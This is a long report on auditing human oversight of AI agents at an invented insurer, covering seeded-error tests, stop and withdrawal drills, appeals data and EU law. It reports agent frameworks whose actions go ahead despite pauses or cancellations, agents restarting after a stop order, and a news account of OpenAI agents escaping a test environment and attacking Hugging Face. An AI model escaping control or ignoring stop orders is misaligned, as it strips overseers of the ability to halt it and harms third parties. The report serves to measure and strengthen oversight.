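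The insurer can test a remedy by assigning it to randomly chosen shifts and comparing how many planted errors staff catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%, it would need about 160 planted errors in each group. It should also measure how much time the remedy takes. If writing down a decision first raises recognition to 45% but halves the number of claims that staff can review, r falls from 20% to 10%, and people stop 2.7% of wrong claims instead of 3.6%. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so a remedy that works in a trial may not last.

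### Whether the agents comply

The invented insurer's agents obey every timely order, but an auditor should not assume that agents will do so. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks, which are software packages for building agents. The tests used small programs, with no AI model, that recorded exactly when an action took effect relative to a pause, rejection, cancellation or timeout. An action counted as having taken effect once the tool could no longer take it back, for example when it had handed over an email for delivery.

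Five of the six frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only that action, and another action in the same step could go ahead. If the insurer's agent asks permission to close a claim and sends the rejection letter at the same time, the letter will already have gone when the employee refuses. Khan also found tools that kept working after a cancellation and actions that took effect after the software had reported a timeout. In the Python and JavaScript versions of one framework, LangGraph, actions that came before a pause ran again when work resumed, so an agent could pay a claimant twice.

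These faults occur only in particular circumstances. When Khan tested the unmodified software with real models, an action running in parallel went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made one change at a time, so the fault did not appear. Khan's remedy, a gate outside the framework that every action must pass, blocked all the violations he measured, but it can't stop actions that bypass it. The work is a preprint by a single researcher who also built the remedy, so others should repeat the tests.

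An auditor can measure c in a copy of the insurer's system with dummy payment and letter services. The auditor triggers rejections, cancellations and timeouts at different times, including while several actions are under way, and records everything that happens afterwards. An order counts as obeyed only if nothing it should have stopped takes effect and nothing happens twice when work resumes.

### Stopping every agent

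Blocking one claim does not stop the agents from making the same mistake on the next one. Stopping all the agents is a different task, because an agent may have delegated work, scheduled a future action or started a program that runs without it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a coordinated shutdown for agents under evaluation. A controller uses records of all running work to cancel current and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It then looks for anything that could continue or restart. The agents must not be able to alter those records. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work. It may also be unable to undo what an agent has already done to another organisation's systems.

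Reid and colleagues suggest three controls. An agent that coordinates others should pass a shutdown signal on to them, agents should expire after a set time in case they lose contact with their coordinator, and the platform should cap how many can run at once. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, add that the mechanism for stopping an agent should be separate from its reasoning, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with it. They also describe milder measures than termination, such as slowing an agent down or isolating it. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?* reports that in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked another AI developer, Hugging Face. Operators therefore cannot assume that agents will stay where the shutdown controls can reach them.

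Financial markets have long dealt with runaway automation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) documents what happened at Knight, a large broker, on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, where an obsolete program remained. When customers' orders reached that server, the program kept sending trades into the market because it did not detect that it had already filled the orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 small orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the system kept running.

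Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect the system, and they had plenty of warning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it, and the monitoring screen did not display limits. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect, so engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to fail in the same way.

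A kill switch in trading cuts a system off from the market, either on a person's order or automatically when the system passes a preset limit. Knight had an automatic one for certain strategies of one trading group, but not for the system that failed. A US rule already required brokers to have controls that would keep orders within preset capital limits, and to review those controls regularly. In its reviews, Knight largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without assessing what would happen if this system malfunctioned. For months, the firm's written description of its systems also left out important trading desks.

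The insurer could set a similar limit, such as an automatic halt when the agents reject twice as many claims in an hour as they normally do. People would exercise their influence in advance by choosing the threshold, so nobody would have to notice the problem as it happens. But a storm might trigger the halt just when claimants most need their money, so the auditor should also test the limit against past storms. The comparison with trading is imperfect because Knight's program ran on eight servers that the firm owned, whereas agents can pass work to other companies' agents.

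### Stop drills

Operators can find out whether they are able to halt a population of agents by practising. A drill needs a complete list of what is running, and the official register is rarely enough. Suppose the invented insurer's register names 40 agents, and the access logs show 36 active ones, of which 30 are on the register. Together the two lists contain 46 agents. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two overlapping counts, and the same formula gives the likely total here:

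$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 36}{30} = 48$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of agents on both. About two agents may therefore be on neither list. The formula assumes that being absent from one list makes an agent no more likely to be absent from the other. If the same informal sub-agents escape both, the true number is higher.

The insurer then gives the order to stop. These results are invented:

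| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to stop 50% of known agents (23 of 46) | 20 seconds |
| Time to stop 95% (44 of 46) | 4 minutes |
| Time to stop all 46 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Restarts | 2 agents, started again by a weekly job |
| Dependent services | The phone line has no claim status, and staff make 30 urgent repair bookings by hand |
| Recovery | 9 hours to clear the backlog, with 3 duplicate payments caught |

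An average stopping time would hide the two agents that kept running for more than three hours. If every agent makes a tool call every six minutes, those two make about 63 calls after the order, while the other 44 make at most about 15 in total. The time to stop the last agent therefore matters far more than the time to stop half of them. The auditor should also record what agents did after the order, since one payment may matter more than 60 file searches.

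An agent that runs every four hours, as those on Moltbook typically did, looks stopped for most of the day. To detect restarts, the auditor should keep watching for at least as long as the longest interval between scheduled runs, which at this insurer is a week. Revoking the agents' passwords and access keys is a useful second safeguard, because an agent that restarts without them can do little.

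People may hesitate to stop the agents if doing so would damage services that depend on them. A manager at an insurer who expects a stop to leave families without emergency repairs may hesitate while the agents keep rejecting valid claims. If the insurer measures the damage in advance, it can find ways to reduce it, such as pausing rejections while payments continue. During the test, the order to stop should come from whoever would be on duty in a real emergency, including at night.

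Some drills should begin with an ambiguous warning and no explanation. Most begin with the order to stop, but at Knight most of the 45 minutes passed before anyone gave that order. The auditor can time how long staff take to notice the warning, decide what to do and find someone with the authority to act, then add this to the stopping time.

Drills carry risks too. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One trading desk was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The insurer should begin with a copy of its system, then move on to a few live agents at a quiet time. The drill should include recovery, with checks that no test data remain, no claim has disappeared and no payment goes out twice.

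### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require some of these abilities for high-risk AI systems, which providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button" (quoted in Bengio and colleagues).

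An amendment adopted in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the stand-alone fields. An insurer should take legal advice on whether its claims agents fall under any of these fields. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors people must catch or how quickly a stop must work, so providers and regulators will have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

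## Measuring whether appeals correct wrong decisions

At the invented insurer, staff stop only 18 of the 500 wrong decisions in a month, so the rest stand unless someone appeals. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,500 of its 10,000 monthly claims, 300 of them wrongly, and 90 people appeal and 54 win. The insurer can truthfully report that 60% of appeals succeed, but even if all 54 people deserved to win, appeals have corrected only 18% of the wrong refusals.

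### The stages of an appeal

To find out where the other 82% are lost, the auditor can follow the 300 wrongly refused claimants from one stage to the next. These figures are invented:

| Stage | Rate | Wrongly refused claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Told of the refusal | 97% | 290 of 300 |
| Told that AI took part | 50% | 145 of 290 |
| Aware of the right to appeal | 60% | 174 of 290 |
| Filed an appeal | 41% | 72 of 174 |
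| Heard by a person able to overrule the agents | 88% | 63 of 72 |
| Won in time | 86% | 54 of 63 |
| Corrected in fact | 100% | 54 of 54 |

The other 18 appeals came from people whose claims the insurer had correctly refused. Claimants can appeal without knowing that AI took part, so the share who know does not reduce the numbers below it. That share still matters because someone who thinks an employee looked at the photographs has less reason to suspect that an agent misread them.

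The auditor can calculate the first two rates from delivery records and the wording of the letters. To measure awareness, the auditor can phone a random sample of refused claimants and ask what they could do if they disagreed, without mentioning appeals first. A hearing counts only if the reviewer opened the file and could change the outcome without anyone else's consent. To measure timing, the auditor should set a deadline, such as the date when a family has to pay for the repair themselves, before seeing the data. A claim counts as corrected once the money has arrived, regardless of its status in the file.

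The insurer would correct the most wrong refusals by telling people they can appeal. If all 290 people who learned of their refusal knew this, and filed at the same rate as those who already know, 120 would file and 90 would win, which would correct 30% of the wrong refusals. If reviewers made no mistakes but no more people appealed, only 24% would be corrected, because 228 of the 300 never appeal.

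### Why the success rate misleads

The success rate can rise while appeals correct fewer errors. If the insurer replaced its online form with a ten-page paper form, only 20 people with very strong cases might appeal, and 18 might win. The success rate would be 90%, but appeals would correct only 6% of the wrong refusals. If every letter instead contained a link for appealing in one click, 400 people might appeal and 150 might win. The success rate would fall to 38%, but appeals would correct half of the wrong refusals.

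Some claimants win on appeal because they send a document that was missing the first time. In these cases, the agents may have judged correctly based on the documents they had. The auditor should record these wins separately and decide beforehand whether a refusal counts as wrong if the insurer never asked for the missing document.

The success rate of appeals depends on which appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, reports 3,488 approved appeals, 3,935 rejected ones and 865 duplicates. Users won 42% of all appeals, or 47% if duplicates are excluded.

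### Auditing the refusals that nobody appealed

The correction rate requires a number that no appeals office holds, namely how many of the people who never appealed had a good case. The insurer can estimate it as follows:

1. List every refusal for which the deadline passed without an appeal. Here there are 1,410.
2. Draw 200 of them at random.
3. Have specialists reassess each one from the original documents, without seeing the agents' reasoning, and contact the claimant if something is missing.
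4. Have a second specialist independently repeat part of the sample, to show how often they disagree.
5. Reassess the 36 lost appeals in the same way.

Suppose the specialists find that 32 of the 200 unappealed refusals were wrong, and 18 of the 36 lost appeals. Let k be the number of wrong refusals that appeals corrected, a the number of wrong refusals among all appealed cases, U the number of unappealed refusals and p̂ the share of the sample that was wrong. The estimated correction rate is

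$$\hat{C} = \frac{k}{a + U\hat{p}} = \frac{54}{72 + 1{,}410 \times 0.16} \approx 18\%$$

With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 24%. That range doesn't account for mistakes by the specialists, which can matter more. If they wrongly faulted 5% of the correct refusals, they would count about 59 correct refusals as errors, on top of the 228 real errors.

The 60% success rate of appeals overstates the share of all refusals that are wrong, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal, at least if they know that they can. Applying that rate to all refusals would be much cheaper than an audit, but it would give 900 wrong refusals instead of 300. The insurer should also pay the 32 claimants whom the audit finds were wrongly refused. The auditor should credit those payments to the audit and leave them out of the correction rate for appeals.

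### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before covering it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the latest full counts. In 2024, insurers made 52.8 million decisions and refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

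That makes roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, with the reversals amounting to 9% of all refusals. Appeals would have corrected 9% of the errors if every refusal had been wrong, and all of the errors if the only wrong refusals were the ones that insurers overturned. The published data cover tens of millions of decisions but are compatible with either extreme.

An audit could narrow this range. In a 2022 report, the US health department's inspector general estimated from a June 2019 sample that 13% of refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That sample was drawn from all refusals, whether or not anyone appealed, and it is too old to combine with the 2024 figures.

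Data for 2025 are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers six insurers with 69% of Medicare Advantage members. These insurers refused 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of appealed refusals. The 67% figure does not show that appeals became less successful, because the new rules require insurers to report only percentages, and KFF therefore had to weight each insurer by its members instead of its appeals. Kaiser Permanente overturned only 40% of appealed refusals in 2025. Its members had appealed just 1.6% of refusals the year before, so weighting by membership probably gives its low rate far more influence on the average than weighting by appeals would.

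The rules for appeals may also affect how often they succeed. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces have no such automatic step. Insurers overturned 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces. The health department's inspector general has suggested that expecting an outside review may make insurers look harder at their refusals. The three programmes cover different patients and treatments, so this is only one possible explanation.

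Insurers use AI to review some requests, but neither dataset separates those requests from the rest. Medicare Advantage is therefore useful only as a comparison. It shows how few people appeal refusals in a large system with established appeal rights, but not whether AI makes appeals work better or worse. A bill before Congress would require plans to report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI.

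### Complaints under the EU Digital Services Act

Online platforms in the EU make many more of their decisions automatically. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to send users a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict content, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains. Users can then complain to the platform and take unresolved disputes to an independent body outside the courts.

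*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed the statements for the second half of 2025 and found that TikTok processed 91% of its own fully automatically. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review. Appeals against these removals therefore challenge decisions that mostly involved no person, although the systems that remove videos are not groups of agents handing work to one another.

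Platforms must disclose in the statements where they used automation, which makes the statements a rare but unreliable source on whether people are told that a machine took part. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its decisions as non-automated although it made them almost instantly, which they consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but labelled no statement as fully automated.

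The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal procedures in two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog post, tallies the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. Among the large social platforms, the rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 46.2% at TikTok. Google Search disclosed no outcomes for another 17.8 million complaints. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) notes that reporting varied between services until the first standardised reports in early 2026, so the difference between 30% and 39.1% is weak evidence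 that the reversal rate rose.

We can compare TikTok's reversals with its total decisions only roughly. TikTok reversed its decision in about 7.1 million of 15.4 million complaints. Over the same period, it recorded 169 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules in the EU's public database, but 259 million in its own report. Reversals equal either 4.2% or 2.8% of these actions, depending on which total is right. Some complaints will also concern decisions outside these totals, including earlier ones.

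Reversals can also help check a platform's claims about its accuracy. TikTok reports a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation, so 2.4% of the items it flags do not break the rules. At that rate, 259 million actions would include about 6.2 million mistakes, fewer than the 7.1 million decisions TikTok reversed after complaints. The two figures don't cover exactly the same decisions, and TikTok may have reversed some decisions out of leniency. But an auditor who found such a mismatch at the insurer should ask for an explanation.

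Some rules may discourage or weaken complaints. In Maynard's tally, platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. The suspensions could also deter people with good cases. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the European Commission has provisionally faulted Meta for not letting users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta disputes the finding.

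### When a won appeal changes nothing

Independent bodies hear very few of these disputes, and a user can win one without any correction. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It saw the disputed content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default.

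Users won 88% of the time if we count defaults as wins, but nobody examined whether the platforms had been wrong in the default cases. The rulings are not binding, and platforms do not consistently report whether they carried them out, so we do not know what share of users got their content or account back. Rulings took 65 days on average, a long time for someone whose income depends on an account.

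Maynard counts 7,770 decided disputes across all such bodies in the second half of 2025, and 85.5% went against the platform. Many of these were probably defaults as well, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of the platforms' error rate. For the first half of 2025, the European Commission reports that 52% of closed cases went against the platform.

### Appeals against a group of agents

Suppose a claimant appeals after the intake agent recorded a burst pipe as slow seepage. The agent that wrote the refusal letter never saw that record, so the letter correctly states that the policy excludes seepage but does not reveal the mistake. No single agent can give the full reasons for the refusal. If someone asks the agent that wrote the letter to explain, it may give a plausible account that has little to do with why the claim failed.

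*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data to the effect of the action, with one entry for each handoff between agents. To test whether refusal letters give the real reasons, an auditor can replay 50 refused claims, changing only the fact that each letter cites. If the refusal disappears in 35 cases, compared with 4 when the auditor changes nothing, the stated reason made the difference in about 31 of the 50. If either of two grounds was enough to refuse a claim, the auditor has to change both, because changing only one would leave the refusal in place.

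**A human reviewer who reads only a summary by the model that made the decision may repeat its error.** To measure this, an auditor can prepare 200 fictional appeals against refusals known to be wrong, then randomly assign half to reviewers who get the usual summary and half to reviewers who see only the original documents. If the first group overturns 45 of 100 refusals and the second overturns 70, the summary lowers the correction rate by 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 38. The test also needs some correct refusals, because otherwise reviewers who overturn everything would score perfectly. A third group could use summaries from a different model family, which might preserve some of the time that summaries save.

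**A correction may not reach the agents that already acted on the error.** By the time the claimant wins, a fraud agent may have flagged the file, the repair firm's agent may have cancelled the builder, and the shared memory may hold the case as an example of seepage. To trace this, the auditor adds a fictional claim containing a distinctive false fact to a test copy of the system, lets the agents process it, and then grants the appeal. The auditor then searches every file and memory for the false fact and reruns each agent to see whether it still acts on it. If the false fact spread to 12 places and the insurer's procedure corrected 7 within a week, the correction reached 58% of them. The repair firm's systems are outside the test, so the auditor should ask the firm to confirm the correction and record "unknown" if it doesn't.

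A successful appeal can also lead to corrections for people who never appealed. If it reveals that the intake agent misreads a certain kind of photograph, the insurer can look for other claims affected by the same error. Finding and correcting 40 of the 228 wrong refusals that were never appealed would raise the share of wrong refusals corrected from 18% to 31%. The auditor should therefore ask what happened after each successful appeal, including whether anyone searched for similar cases.

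### Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

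The main limit of Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an insurer whose staff sign every refusal may argue that it does not apply. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, token involvement is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A seeded test in which staff catch only 30% of errors would be relevant to whether their involvement is token, but it would not settle the legal question.

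Article 22 of the GDPR may also apply to a chain of systems. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to an assessment agent if the payment stage always adopts its figure. People seeking an explanation mostly rely on Article 15, which entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so an auditor should check which wording is in force.

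Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give them a right to have the decision reviewed or reversed, and it applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right to an explanation.

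Article 86 would probably not help the burst-pipe claimant, because the only insurance uses on the Act's high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. People may also be unable to use the article until December 2027, when the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in Article 14, now start. The chapter containing Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the article depends on a system being high-risk.

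## Measuring whether people can leave, and what they could still do

An insurer that corrects few of its mistakes on appeal may still have to listen to customers who can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave (exit) or press for improvement (voice). Objections and appeals are forms of voice.

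People who leave no longer have to live with the agents' decisions, and the threat of leaving gives complaints force. Suppose a policyholder of the invented insurer wants a change that is worth $200 a year to her. The insurer has a reason to take her complaint seriously if cancelling would cost her $80 in fees and time, but it can expect her to stay if cancelling would cost $500. The threat also fails if the insurer would be glad to lose her, perhaps because she claims often.

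The political scientists Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) modelled this argument formally and concluded that voice is powerful only when a person can exit. This goes too far, because their model sets aside how people come to act together. People who cannot leave have more reason to organise. For example, a government that multiplies the price of water may face mass protests because nobody can do without water.

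Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. If the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their most effective critics. Similarly, if the insurer let claimants have staff decide their claims instead of AI agents, the people most likely to complain might be the first to switch. Complaints about the agents would then fall even if the agents had not improved.

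### Leaving a supplier and leaving the agents

An individual opts out by asking for a decision without agents or by moving to a company that doesn't use them. Cancelling an insurance policy doesn't help with a claim that is already open, because only the current insurer owes the money. The claimant can then avoid the agents only if that insurer offers a way to handle the claim without them.

How much people lose by opting out also depends on what everyone else does. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of large language models in South Korea to work without them for four days. One participant had once considered it cheating to use the models, but now felt that "you're the only one losing out if you don't".

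The insurer could change supplier by replacing all 40 of its agents with another company's. This option gives it bargaining power over its supplier, but switching isn't an exit from agents. Claimants would still face automated decisions, staff would be no better able to do the work themselves, and the new agents might even run on the same model. Hirschman's argument has a similar limit in markets where every seller has the same fault. If three carmakers all sell unsafe cars, customers who move between them put little pressure on any of them.

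People can also switch suppliers instead of relying on other people. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues preferred to switch from ChatGPT to Grok, a competing model, rather than ask another person for a different perspective. An auditor should therefore check separately whether the insurer could leave its supplier and whether it could do without agents.

A society can also withdraw agents from a whole function, such as home insurance claims. This is harder than it looks to a single insurer, because every insurer would need experienced staff at the same time.

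### What to measure

These results are invented:

| Measure | A claimant who wants staff to decide | The insurer doing without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a route without agents? | Yes, through a form on the website | Yes, a written plan for processing claims by hand |
| Extra cost and delay | No fee, but 19 days instead of 3 | 6 more staff |
| Data and permissions that can be taken along | The photographs and forms, but not the repair booking | The claim files, but not the agents' access to repair firms' calendars |
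| Share who try and succeed | 90 of 200 a month | No attempt so far |
| Result of a drill | 11 of 20 test requests avoid every agent | Staff settle 60% of claims in time |

Permissions can matter as much as data. If the repair firms accept bookings only through an account that the agents use, an employee who has the whole file still can't send a builder.

To measure how many requests succeed, the auditor should follow each one to its end and check the log for any agent that handled the file. Of the 200 claimants who ask for staff to decide, 70 give up during the wait. Another 40 get a letter signed by an employee who relied on an agent's summary. The other 90 (45%) get what they asked for.

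Even when few claimants ask for a person to decide, others may want one. Suppose the auditor phones 300 of the 9,800 claimants who didn't ask, and 30 say they would have wanted a person to decide but did not know they could ask. That suggests about 980 such claimants a month, so the route would work for only 90 of the roughly 1,180 people who want it, or 8%. People don't always do what they tell an interviewer, so the auditor could also mention the option prominently in a random half of letters and count the additional requests.

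### EU rules on switching and data portability

EU law does more to help customers change supplier than to help them do without agents. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to move to another supplier or to their own servers. The Act probably covers most agents that a supplier runs in the cloud. The supplier can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days after that. If meeting the 30-day limit is technically unfeasible, the supplier must explain why and can take up to seven months.

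The customer can take the data it entered and data generated by its use of the service, but not the supplier's trade secrets. Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge only what the switch costs them, and after that they may not charge for switching. Services built mainly to one customer's specifications are exempt from some of these duties, including the ban on charges. The European Commission proposed further exceptions in November 2025, so an auditor should check which text is in force.

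Most insurers also fall under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. It requires firms to have an exit strategy for technology services that support critical or important functions, and to test and periodically review their exit plans. An insurer might satisfy this requirement with a plan to run different agents on its own servers, so even a well-tested exit plan may not show whether staff could do the work without agents.

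Individuals have a narrower right under Article 20 of the GDPR. They can get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they provided if the organisation processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. A claimant could take her photographs to another insurer, but probably not a fraud score that an agent inferred from them. None of these portability rules requires a company to keep offering a process that doesn't use agents. Article 22 comes closer to requiring this, but it covers only fully automated decisions.

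### A withdrawal drill

A stop drill tests whether the agents halt. A withdrawal drill tests what people can do once the agents are gone. The insurer could run one as follows:

1. Choose an ordinary week and set a deadline for each type of claim in advance.
2. Block staff from using the agents, their summaries and any other AI assistant.
3. Give staff all the new claims in random order, while the agents process copies in the background.
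4. Shortly before a claim's deadline, let the agents take over if staff have not settled it, so that no claimant loses out.
5. Count the claims that staff settled in time, and have specialists check a random sample for mistakes.

Suppose 2,500 claims arrive in a week and the 8 employees settle 1,500 of them (60%) in time. Working 40 hours each, they spend about 13 minutes on a claim. At that pace, the insurer would need 14 employees to keep up. With only 8, the backlog would grow by 1,000 claims a week.

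The 60% needs a breakdown by type of claim. Staff might settle 1,400 of 1,900 small claims (74%) but only 100 of 600 large ones (17%). A manager who knew only the overall figure could decide to switch the agents off and leave the families with the worst damage waiting. The 60% also includes claims that staff decided wrongly. If specialists find that staff decided 90% of their settled claims correctly, staff settled 54% of all claims correctly and in time.

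A single week can mislead in either direction. Staff may work overtime that they could not sustain for a month, or they may start slowly and get faster as they relearn old procedures. The week after a storm would give a worse result than an ordinary week. The drill measures how much people can do without agents, but finding out why they do less takes separate tests of their skills. Repeating the drill shows whether the share of work they can do without agents is falling.

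Results from individual companies can't simply be added together to get a result for society, because companies that withdraw their agents at the same time compete for the same workers. Suppose 50 similar insurers would each need 6 more employees to work without their agents, but only 100 experienced claims handlers are looking for work. Any one insurer could hire enough people if it withdrew its agents alone. If all 50 did so together, each would get 2 new employees on average and could settle about 75% of its claims in time.

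### When AI has suddenly disappeared

Real interruptions can provide evidence without a drill. In April 2023, when few companies had built their work around AI, Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) estimated the ban's effect on software developers from their activity on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), the study found that losing access had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' output during the short period it covered, and that less experienced developers improved on both measures. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also reports this improvement and suggests that ChatGPT may have been hindering these developers.

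The ChatGPT ban is weak evidence about today's agents. ChatGPT was then less than six months old and mostly answered questions, so developers still did the work themselves. Some could also have evaded the block or used another tool.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied a call centre where an AI assistant supported the staff. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than before they got it. This counts against assuming that using AI always leaves people less able to work alone. However, these workers had kept talking to customers throughout, while the insurer's staff see only a fifth of claims before the decision takes effect.

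Neither case shows what happens to people who use AI for most of their work. The diary study by Oh and colleagues comes closer, though it didn't measure the effect on output. Participants underestimated how long tasks would take without a model, accepted lower standards in reading and writing, and postponed or abandoned some tasks. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. Withdrawal studies that rely on volunteers may therefore miss the people who would lose most from stopping.

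The ten participants, six of them students, also reported benefits. Some understood their work better or found that other people helped them more than a model did. Oh and colleagues think the disruption reflects how people have reorganised their work around the models, and caution against treating it as a loss of individual skill. An employee in a drill may likewise know how to assess a claim but no longer have the forms, contacts or time to do it.

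Researchers could use newer outages to make better measurements. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the internet's traffic, interrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. News reports described how heavily workers had come to rely on ChatGPT, but they don't show how much work people could still do without it.

The insurer can use its own outages to measure how much people can do without the agents, by comparing output with that of similar days. It should include the days afterwards, since people may wait for the agents to return. Suppose the insurer normally settles 500 claims a day, but settles 300 on the day of an outage and 580 on each of the next two days. The outage delayed 200 claims, but after two days the insurer is only 40 behind. A longer outage could do more damage than this suggests, because people could not keep putting off the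 work until the agents returned.

Experiments that give people AI don't directly measure how well those people would work if it were taken away. *Beyond Code* cites a field experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed about 26% more tasks. If removing Copilot exactly reversed the gain, they would complete about 21% fewer tasks. The drop could be larger if developers had lost skills or abandoned old routines, or smaller if they had learned from the tool.

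### Power as the ability to reach many goals

A drill covers one job, but people have many goals, and their goals change. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines a person's power as roughly the number of different goals the person could reach. The paper proposes giving AI systems the objective of increasing this power, but the definition is also useful for measuring dependence.

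The idea comes from an older measure called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. If a is a person's action and s′ is the state of the world that follows, empowerment is

$$E = \max_{\pi} \, I_\pi(a; s')$$

where I is the mutual information, or how much the action reveals about the outcome, and π is the probability with which the person takes each action. Someone with eight buttons that each open a different door has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ is 8. If all eight buttons open the same door, she has none. The measure doesn't consider whether she could find the button for the door she wants.

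Heitzig and Potham instead start from goals. In the version they derive in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want. Her capability C to reach goal g is 1 if she has already reached it. Otherwise it is the average capability she will have one step later, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. This makes C a probability of success with a deduction for delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal that she is certain to reach in ten steps counts as about 0.90. Her power in bits is

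$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. Squaring the capabilities gives more weight to reliable options. A person who can be sure of reaching either of two goals has a sum of 2, or 1 bit. A person with four goals and a 50% chance of reaching each has a sum of only 1, or 0 bits.

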